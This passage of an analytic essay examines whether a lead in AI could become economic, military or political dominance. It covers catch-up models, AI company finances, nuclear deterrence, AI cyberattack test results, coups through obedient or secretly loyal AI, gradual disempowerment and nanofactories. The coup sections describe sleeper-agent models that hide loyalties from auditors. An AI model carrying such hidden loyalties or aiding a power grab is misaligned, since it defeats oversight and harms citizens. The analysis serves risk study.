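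Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in deployment, both measured as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *bz*

*a* and *b* are negative when each gap would shrink on its own. *β* is the strength of learning from deployment, and *ρ* is how strongly better AI increases deployment. The gaps close only if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. Suppose copying alone would halve each gap every three and a half years, so that *a* and *b* are both −0.2 and *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though the follower copies just as quickly.

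A positive *a* represents an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in AI quality directly produces a larger lead. In the model, a lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. A hardware shortage at first limits the leader, which cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run. But if the leader spends its higher income on more hardware than the follower can afford, the shortage limits the follower instead.

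Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen coefficients and head starts of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. Sytsma also counts these runs as decisive economic advantages, although few people would call a 30% lead dominance.

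These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so on average five draws in eight included an intelligence explosion. The upper limit comes from assuming that automated research would quadruple the pace of software progress and that a quarter of the speed-up, a share nobody has measured, would stay with the leader despite imitation. Even among draws with no intelligence explosion, the ranges favour divergence when hardware is plentiful, because *ab* is at most 0.11 while *βρ* averages 0.25.

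The simulations are more informative about when a follower should act. Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and had the follower intervene when the gap was fivefold. In runs without an intelligence explosion, restricting the leader's chips, infrastructure and learning together kept the gap from reaching 100-fold within the 20 years in 30% to 93% of cases, depending on how forceful the restrictions were. In runs with an intelligence explosion, the restrictions succeeded in only 3% to 12% of cases. Applying the strongest version earlier raised the success rate to about 25%.

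The model leaves out trade in goods, policy changes other than these packages, and loss of control over the AI. It also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. It assumes that copying works at the same strength however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if the follower's catch-up intensified as the gap grew, the leader's advantage would level off at a very large but finite size. The study shows that dominance could emerge from ordinary economic feedback, but how likely that is depends on coefficients for which there is no evidence yet.

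### Would an AI company keep the value it creates?

A country's output includes the profits of all its companies, the wages of its workers and much of what the companies' customers gain, while a single company has only what it can charge for. Suppose an AI system can do for $1 a job that now costs a business $100. A monopolist could charge nearly $100 and keep almost all of the $99 saving. If a rival offers an equally good system, each company has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches $1, and customers keep about $99. If the rival's system is slightly worse, the leader can charge extra only for the difference in quality.

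The market in late 2026 is closer to the competitive case. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models and prices are falling quickly, so a company can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly. An AI company that buys scarce chips and computing power from a few suppliers may also have to pay them much of its revenue.

Anthropic's accounts show both the growth and the costs. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the filing also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes that loss to accounting, because the rising value of Anthropic's shares increased what it owed on notes tied to them. Anthropic's business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first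 half of the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that its revenue now exceeds its computing costs, which was not always true.

However, the company has committed to spending far more than its revenue. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlights commitments of $441 billion. Anthropic is betting that sales will keep growing quickly, but even if they do, a large part of the money will go to its suppliers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also describes using AI to improve AI as central to its business in the filing, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. The warning suggests that Anthropic thinks its current customers could leave for a competitor.

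Davidson's example of a German factory shows how the gains might later be divided. An American AI company with no competitors could charge the manufacturer a monopoly price and take most of the profit. If several AI companies competed, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit, because its machines and skilled workers would be scarcer than AI advice. An AI company would capture far more if it stayed well ahead for years, or if it stopped selling its best AI and used it to compete with its customers.

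### A valuation is not control

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, that the company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each and that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. That valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects what investors expect the company to earn in future, discounted for the risk that it won't. At 20 times annual profit, it would require Anthropic to earn nearly $90 billion a year.

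Expectations can change quickly. Fortune reported in two December articles that the shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing and were about 45% above that price by December 4. The company's market value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in roughly two weeks, though little about its products, staff or computing power can have changed in that time.

A company cannot spend its market value, which belongs to its shareholders. It can sell new shares or use them to buy other companies, and a high share price makes both easier. Before its listing, Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. But owners have to be willing to sell, and governments can block a purchase or tax the proceeds. The people who own most of the shares may not control the company either, because Anthropic's founders hold a special class of stock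 that Mowshowitz expects will let them run it indefinitely.

The sums are also small next to the world economy. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If Anthropic could exchange its whole first-day valuation for factories, mines and power stations, it would own about 0.4% of that capital.

### From wages to the owners of capital

The case for concentration looks stronger for the owners of capital as a group. Capital here means everything productive except labour, including machines, buildings, chips and robots. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would send nearly all income to capital owners.

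The argument depends on how easily capital can replace labour. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one becomes less valuable and labour becomes more valuable. This effect has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. A robot that needs no worker stays useful however many robots there are. Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly firms shift from workers to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. In the standard model, if σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^(1 − 1/σ), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour.

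Suppose capital earns a third of all income and then grows 100-fold while the workforce stays the same. Capital's new share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.5%, because labour has become scarce relative to capital. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 83%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital has not replaced labour easily. They expect advanced AI and robots to change that.

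Ownership is much more concentrated than income. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of public shares over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. The most valuable AI companies may also stay private while they grow fastest, in which case only founders, employees and large investors would share in those gains.

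Trammell and Patel think poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have caught up largely by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. If robots did the work, a large workforce would no longer be an advantage, and a country's relative income would depend on how much capital it started with. This weakens Davidson's objection about copying, because a poor country that copied the leader's robots would still have to find the capital to build them.

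In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), Brian Albrecht disputes the extreme version, in which nearly all income goes to capital. Capital's share could rise from 30% to 70% and stay there. For it to approach 100%, people would have to have no advantage in any task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital grows only while it earns enough to replace worn-out machines and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht puts the return savers need, after depreciation, at perhaps 3% to 5% a year. Shortages of land or energy might push returns below that level. Rapid progress also makes chips and robots obsolete sooner, so investors have to replace them more often.

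Albrecht's argument is persuasive against the claim that labour's share of income must fall to zero. A rise in capital's share to 70% would still be a historic transfer to owners, and given how unequally people own company shares, it could leave a small minority with most of the world's income. It wouldn't necessarily make workers poorer. Even if labour's share fell from 50% to 5%, workers would earn as much in total as before if the economy grew to ten times its size. A higher share for capital also doesn't make any one owner dominant, since thousands of companies and millions of investors could own the robots and compete with one another.

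### Could one company outgrow the world?

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could turn a lead in AI into economic dominance. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps because it automated its research before anyone else and then bought up most of the available computing power. It would then control nearly all the world's effective intellectual labour but very little of its physical capital. To dominate the economy, it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

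The company could not buy that much. Davidson supposes, generously, that it starts with $1 trillion of equipment that can build more of itself. Nine doublings would turn this into $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. To do this during a monopoly that lasted another nine months, the equipment would have to double every month. If it doubled every year, as Davidson expected soon after AGI, the company would need almost nine years. Binder's faster estimate of four to eight months per doubling would cut that to three to six years. Davidson later decided that the analysis should start from the much more capable AI that would exist just after an intelligence explosion, and that this made success more plausible.

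A critic replying to Davidson's article argued that even a company only six months ahead could turn its lead into economic dominance, because people would still copy its technology at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still take months to dismantle a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. The company could sell drugs, software and entertainment to pay for materials and labour, while keeping its best AI and industrial technology to itself. Once it could expand using only its own robots, it would no longer need customers.

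Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention if the followers had good AI of their own. The critic replied that they would not have it during the months that mattered, and Davidson conceded that copying might then be too slow. But he still expected AI progress to slow down before the physical build-out was finished, which would give other countries years to catch up using nearly equal AI. The critic expected AI progress and the build-out to overlap, so that the company would have more than half of the world's useful equipment before anyone else's AI was good enough.

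They also disagreed about the bargaining power of existing firms. Davidson said that a company in a hurry would want ASML's machines and expertise, and that ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months to deal with the second-best AI company. The critic suggested that the AI company could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such firms keep important knowledge offline and in their employees' heads, and thought that working around them would take many months. Davidson agreed that a company that could sabotage its rivals' AI for years would be in a far stronger position, because ASML would then have no other AI company to wait for.

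Whether the critic is right depends mainly on how fast the equipment doubles compared with how long the monopoly lasts. The equipment would have to double every three weeks to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion in six months, even if the rest of the world built nothing. The fastest doubling time in Binder's central range is four months. The critic answered that superintelligent AI might invent far faster ways of making things, possibly including molecular machines, within three months. The critic put the chance of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

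## How could AI become military or political control?

A government or company with the best AI might use it to dominate other states or to take control of its own country. Dominating other states would require overcoming their armies and, for the nine states that have them, nuclear weapons. Soldiers, officials and judges might refuse to cooperate with a takeover at home, but AI could replace many of them. Seizing a country from within may therefore take a smaller lead in AI than defeating a nuclear-armed rival.

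### Could a few months' lead defeat a nuclear power?

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds superintelligence could cheaply neutralize every opponent's defences. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader could have substantially superhuman AI while its rivals had only roughly human-level AI. He expected the resulting military advantage to overcome even nuclear deterrents. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce military technology that would let one actor defeat all the others.

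A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to retaliate. To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy most of the state's weapons before launch and intercept nearly all the rest. Suppose the state has *N* warheads, and the attacker destroys a share *d* of them before launch and intercepts a share *i* of the rest. The number expected to land is *N*(1 − *d*)(1 − *i*). If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none lands is [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *i*)]^*N*. The table compares an arsenal of 300 warheads with one of 1,700, roughly the number Russia keeps deployed.

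| Warheads | Destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Expected to land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1,700 | 95% | 90% | 8.5 | 0.02% |
| 1,700 | 99% | 99% | 0.17 | 84% |

Even with 99% success at both stages, an attack on the larger arsenal would carry about a one in six chance of a nuclear explosion in the attacker's own country. In reality, the warheads' chances of getting through are linked. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so an attacker that missed it could face all of them, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so it would have to rely on its own estimates of these success rates.

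### The proposed routes

A cyberattack would be the fastest route because it needs no new factories. An AI that was far better at hacking than the defenders might disable warning systems or block launch orders. But nuclear forces keep some instructions offline. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The cyberattack would also have to succeed everywhere at nearly the same time, because a state that noticed its warning systems failing might disperse its missiles or launch them.

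AI could help more in finding mobile missile launchers, by searching satellite images much faster than human analysts can. Such searches have a poor record. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors are much better now, but an attacker whose missiles take half an hour to arrive still has to know where each launcher will be when they land.

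Submarines are harder to find because seawater absorbs light and most radio waves. AI can pick a faint sound out of background noise, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it, and covering the oceans with sensors would take years. The state hiding its weapons can use AI too. Amadori and colleagues list "fog-of-war machines" among the expected technologies, and these would help that state by making battlefield information untrustworthy.

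Aschenbrenner suggested that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. The United States had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles in 2025. Building thousands per missile would require something like the industrial explosion, and Binder expects production to take several years to double for the first time. A rival could see the factories being built and respond by building more missiles, finding other ways to deliver its warheads, or attacking before the defences were finished.

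Autonomous weapons, such as huge swarms of coordinated drones, might defeat any conventional army. But they would not stop a missile in flight, and a nuclear-armed state losing a conventional war could threaten to use its nuclear weapons. The most exposed countries are therefore those with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally, a group that includes the great majority of countries.

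Faster weapons research could improve all of these methods. It could also produce weapons that nobody has thought of yet, or that people have only proposed, such as those made by molecular manufacturing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, suggests that AI from a single project could do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A new kind of weapon is the hardest possibility for those who trust in deterrence to rule out, because nobody can calculate how well submarines would survive an unknown weapon. But a design still has to be tested, manufactured and deployed.

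Aschenbrenner also wrote that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If the leader needs years to turn better AI into better weapons, a rival a few months behind will have its own superintelligence for most of that time, so the argument that months could be decisive is incomplete. A lead of months would be enough only if the leader could produce decisive weapons almost at once, or could use its AI to stop the rival from catching up.

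A surviving nuclear arsenal would deter invasion, but its owner might still lose nearly all its influence. A leader in AI could leave the arsenal alone and still outgrow its owner, win over the owner's allies and decide what happened in the rest of the world.

### What AI can do now in cyberattacks

Cyberattack is the route with the clearest public evidence of what AI can already do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the newest results, from a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without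 human help in all 12 runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks had improved very quickly by April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

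The Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A military network has people and software looking for intruders, and a mistake by the attacker can alert them.

AI models perform worse in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

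OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and Constantin reports that the institute considers its own results consistent with the rating. A model at that level could do enormous damage to hospitals, banks or power grids. Disarming a nuclear state would be much harder, because the attacker would have to enter isolated military networks of several different designs, stay hidden from people searching for it, and disable every important launch system at the same time. Even then, the missiles would be intact, and their crews could start repairing the controls.

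Others may soon acquire the same hacking abilities. In tests covering models up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps in ability that came later. If they do, a defender can search its own networks with tools only months older than the attacker's.

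### The threat of preventive sabotage

A state that feared falling behind might attack its rival's AI project before the project could produce decisive weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, March 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. According to the summary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and each would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to its survival. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If each side expects the other to sabotage any bid for sole control, neither gains by making one.

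The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear attack, whereas preventive sabotage requires it to judge that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead and to act in time. The wide range of METR's estimates from inside Anthropic shows that this judgment is difficult even with extensive access. A foreign intelligence service would know less, so it might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

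Sabotaging an AI project may only delay it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer could keep copies of its models elsewhere and move the work to other data centres. Bombing the data centres would cause a longer delay, but it would be an act of war. The target's nuclear weapons might deter such a strike, so a threat to attack might not be believable.

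A state that expected permanent subordination might take that risk anyway, and even a modest chance of this could restrain a leader. Delaying the leader by six months could also be very valuable to a rival that was only three months behind. The rival would have reason to act early, since in Sytsma's simulations restrictions on the leader rarely prevented an enormous gap once an intelligence explosion had begun. The threat is most credible against a large, visible project that advances over several years, and least credible against a fast, secret intelligence explosion, where a few months' lead would matter most. The threat also gives a leader a reason to hide its progress.

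### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Amadori and colleagues observe that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable internally. Its leaders, or the company that built the technology, could turn it against the state's own institutions. In the Forethought report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study how a small group, or even one person, might do this. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely faced even an attempt. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

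AI workers could be loyal only to an institution's leader, even before anyone intended a coup. In one of the report's examples, a company builds AI to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers successfully argue that the extra rules would harm productivity. The AI then carries out any legal instruction, including ones that make a later coup possible.

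AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the government or the public while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. At present, putting a hidden loyalty into a leading model would take so much technical work that other employees at the company would probably notice. But if AI systems did all of the company's research, its chief executive could order them to insert the loyalty, and each generation of models could then pass it on to the next. Auditors might miss it if the company's AI was much better at hiding the loyalty than the auditors' AI was at finding it.

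The paper's remaining concern is exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. It predicts that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced AI, and that fewer people inside each company will have full use of it. A mild version of this has already occurred. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. The National Security Agency had access, while the agency responsible for protecting US civilian government networks did not. Preventing misuse is a good reason to restrict a dangerous model, but an official could also use it as an excuse to keep exclusive access.

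These risks can reinforce one another. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers could use them to build hidden loyalties into the models the company sells to the army. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal machines into the armed forces without provoking resistance.

### From an automated army to a coup

Suppose that tension with a foreign rival pushes a government to quickly replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the president but never specify which takes priority. Two years later, the president loses an election and has AI advisers draft a plausible legal argument that the result is void. The robots then follow the president's order to surround the legislature.

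If a president ordered a human army to move against the legislature, the plan could fail at many points. A general could refuse to pass on the order, or a junior officer could warn the legislature. Soldiers could refuse to march or to fire at a crowd blocking the road. Another unit could defend the legislature. If robots that obey the president replace some units, nobody in those units can refuse. If AI has also replaced civil servants, nobody in the ministries will decline to carry out the president's decrees or leak them to journalists. If it has replaced most other workers, a general strike will achieve little. The president could later replace even the people who supported the coup.

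Only part of the army would need to be automated for a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They also describe how someone outside the chain of command could take over the machines through hidden loyalties or hacking. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, because the weapons might share the same flaws. In another scenario, the leader of a company with its own factories and robots secretly builds an army. Today that would take so many people and so much time that the authorities would find out.

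These scenarios all require AI far more capable than today's, and those involving loyal or compromised military machines also require armed forces to adopt such machines widely. Generals know the dangers of unreliable weapons and do not want to become unnecessary. They would be most likely to accept a bad command structure during a war or crisis, when delay seemed more dangerous.

The rest of the army might also refuse to stand aside, since human units might be more willing to fight robots than to fight fellow soldiers. One reply is that a plotter might use AI to make success seem inevitable. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have it tell them all at the same time that the army already supported the coup.

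AI could also make coups harder. Soldiers may give in to threats one at a time, but a model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them in every robot that ran it. The training would have to cover cases where a president, a court and a legislature each claim the law is on their side. It would also have to withstand the machines' owner trying to remove it. Whether military automation makes a coup more likely therefore depends heavily on who decides which orders the machines must refuse.

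In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar puts less weight on robot armies than on powerful organizations using AI to manipulate public opinion against their opponents and to make deals with anyone who might stand in their way. People might fail to defend their institutions because events move too fast for them to understand or because the powerful deliberately confuse them. Hadshar adds that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, power would probably become only moderately concentrated, staying within the historical range.

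### Losing control without a coup

A country's people could also lose control of their government without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a state has less reason to listen to its citizens when it no longer needs their labour or taxes. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government loses money when people are too sick or too poorly educated to work. If AI did most of the work, most revenue would have to come from the profits of its owners, and the government's finances would depend more on keeping data centres running than on citizens' health and education.

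Each step in handing government work to AI could look sensible. A government that kept human administrators might fall behind foreign rivals that had replaced theirs. AI officials would work around the clock, cost less and refuse bribes. Crime might fall and public services improve. Politicians would come to rely on AI to draft laws, and then to tell them what the existing law meant. The law could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. Citizens would still vote, but police with AI surveillance might be able to break up a protest movement before it had any effect.

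The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the government power over people, who would depend on it for their living instead of funding it through their taxes. They see a similar problem with checks and balances in general. Governments can restrain companies, but companies can also capture governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades by using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes.

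This process could end without even a small group of people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people as a whole could lose influence, including presidents and chief executives who approve AI decisions they no longer understand. But as long as they could still control the systems, the people who owned the AI or directed the state could have far more power than everyone else.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment would probably cause a political crisis long before machines ran the police and the army, while voters and strikers still had the leverage to demand limits on AI or a share in its ownership. The assumption is more plausible if automation moves slowly enough that no single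 year's changes provoke a revolt, or so quickly that people lose their leverage before they organize.

Governments also serve many people they don't need economically. Retired people do little paid work and cost a great deal, yet democracies treat them generously because they vote, and younger people care about them and expect to retire too. Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries despite its enormous oil revenue. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand a change in where the government's money comes from.

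These examples weaken the claim that losing economic leverage leads to losing political power, but neither fully tests it. Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them as workers, and retired people live among workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation the state needs. Every democracy so far has needed the cooperation of most of its people. A democracy that automated its economy but kept human soldiers and officials would still depend on people who could refuse an order to cancel an election.

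## What would molecular manufacturing add to its owner's power?

Molecular manufacturing would let its owner multiply factories in days instead of years. That would remove the main obstacle to an AI company's economic dominance, its lack of physical equipment. Davidson thought such a company would need to double its equipment nine times. Ordinary robots would take three to nine years to do that, while factories that copied themselves every day would take nine days. But nobody has built such a factory, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone can. One of the most advanced structures that researchers built by molecular manufacturing in 2026 was a pattern of 18 carbon atoms.

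### How a nanofactory would work

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random until the right ones react. Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, proposed machines called assemblers that would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it into place, so that a bond formed there and nowhere else. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) explains that a mechanical push would supply any energy the reaction needed, which is why the process is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler cited living cells as evidence that molecular machines can work. A ribosome, for example, reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into a protein in the specified order.

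The assemblers in *Engines of Creation* could copy themselves, and many readers imagined swarms escaping and consuming the living world, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo". Drexler later complained that a misreading of the book had made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade. *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book, analysed factories whose molecular machinery stays in place, as in an ordinary factory. In a 2015 interview with the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Drexler stressed that the two books describe different capabilities.

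A nanofactory would build large objects in stages. Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described the process in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Each assembler would spend a few hours making a "nanoblock" big enough to contain a motor, a computer or another assembler. Simple robots would push the blocks together, and larger robots would join the results. If each round joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, only 19 rounds are needed to turn 200-nanometre cubes into an object 10 centimetres wide. Designers could choose from a set of tested blocks without thinking about atoms, much as programmers ignore individual transistors. The factory would itself be made of nanoblocks, so it could make another factory.

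GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review for Open Philanthropy, lists the performance that Drexler claimed in *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second and position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. Together, the devices would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Their products could include materials about a hundred times as strong as structural steel. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so if each operation added one atom, making a kilogram in that time would require about five thousand trillion devices working at once.

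### Thirty doublings

*Nanosystems* also claims that a production system could double its own equipment in under 10,000 seconds. Even a much slower rate would be extraordinary. If a one-kilogram factory copied itself in a day, and every copy did the same, the factories would weigh 2^*n* kilograms after *n* days. They would pass a million tonnes on day 30 (2^30 = 1,073,741,824). The table compares them with the factories of a rival that starts a week later.

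| Day | Leader's factories | Rival's factories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | 8 kilograms |
| 20 | 1,049 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
| 30 | 1.07 million tonnes | 8,389 tonnes |
| 40 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 8.6 million tonnes |

The world makes about five million tonnes of steel a day, so the leader's factories would still be a small part of world industry on day 30. By day 41 they would weigh more than all the steel the world makes in a year. The rival's factories would weigh 1/128 as much as the leader's throughout. At the doubling rate in *Nanosystems*, 30 doublings would take three and a half days, and a one-day lead would give the leader about 400 times as many factories as the rival.

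This arithmetic leaves out limits on energy, raw materials and the removal of waste heat, any of which would eventually stop the growth. A rival that later reached the same limits would catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted, either to stop the rival or to take the resources that both needed.

The owner would also have to decide when to switch from making factories to making goods. On day 30, a million tonnes of factories could produce a million tonnes of goods a day, or a billion one-kilogram drones.

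### Weapons without an arms industry

An owner could turn this output into military power quickly because one factory could make almost any product. GiveWell's review suggests the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. To make such things today, a country needs specialized plants, skilled workers and hundreds of suppliers. With a nanofactory, it would need the design, raw materials and energy.

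Designing weapons would also take less time. Engineers often wait weeks or months for the parts of a prototype, but a nanofactory could make a test version in hours and a corrected version the same day. Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Phoenix, argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that a country could then produce vast numbers of an approved weapon overnight. He thought this would make it nearly impossible to know how strong a neighbour might soon become. A nanofactory might fit on a desk, which would make it harder for satellites and inspectors to find than the large industrial sites that nuclear programmes need.

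Treder expected this uncertainty to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that feared a sudden build-up might strike first. The technology could also weaken governments at home, because a faction with one nanofactory could arm itself without controlling a port, an arsenal or a tax system. Treder foresaw repeated coups and civil wars. These dangers depend on many groups having nanofactories. If only one group had them, its rivals could not match its weapons, and the result would be closer to dominance than an arms race.

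### The end of dependence on trade

Treder's other main argument is that countries that rely on one another for oil, food, machines and customers have a reason to stay on good terms, and that this reason would weaken if each could make what it needed from local materials. Military security would then become the main concern. Trade does not always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. But dependence on trade also limits what a powerful country can do, because its suppliers can refuse to sell.

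Nanofactories could remove that limit for companies as well as countries. Their owner might make its own computers without TSMC or Nvidia, and would escape the bargaining power Davidson expected ASML to have. Phoenix claimed that whoever controlled the technology could produce more computers than the rest of the world combined.

Countries that depend on selling labour or raw materials would lose bargaining power. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) predicts that they would rely on the leading countries for access to the new technology, and might have to make political concessions in return. Great powers could then compete for client states as they did in the age of empire. Treder thought China might welcome molecular manufacturing as a way to reduce poverty, but warned that its economy would suffer when foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods.

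Drexler and two co-authors also explored the attraction of self-sufficiency in a scenario published by the Foresight Institute. An isolated Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret, hoping to end its dependence on foreign food, raw materials and politics. Despite the secrecy, a French laboratory soon succeeds with a different method, and the United States follows a year later. Each bloc then pursues weapons in secret. Their strategists keep finding ways for a superior power to make a safe first strike, and see no way to build defences in time.

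Wide ownership of nanofactories would not necessarily spread power evenly. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2007), imagines small general-purpose factories in or near people's homes. Making another chair or car would cost little beyond materials and energy, and most of the price would pay for the design. Companies that owned the technical standards for the factories could hold a commanding position, as Intel and Microsoft did in personal computers.

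### The leading force

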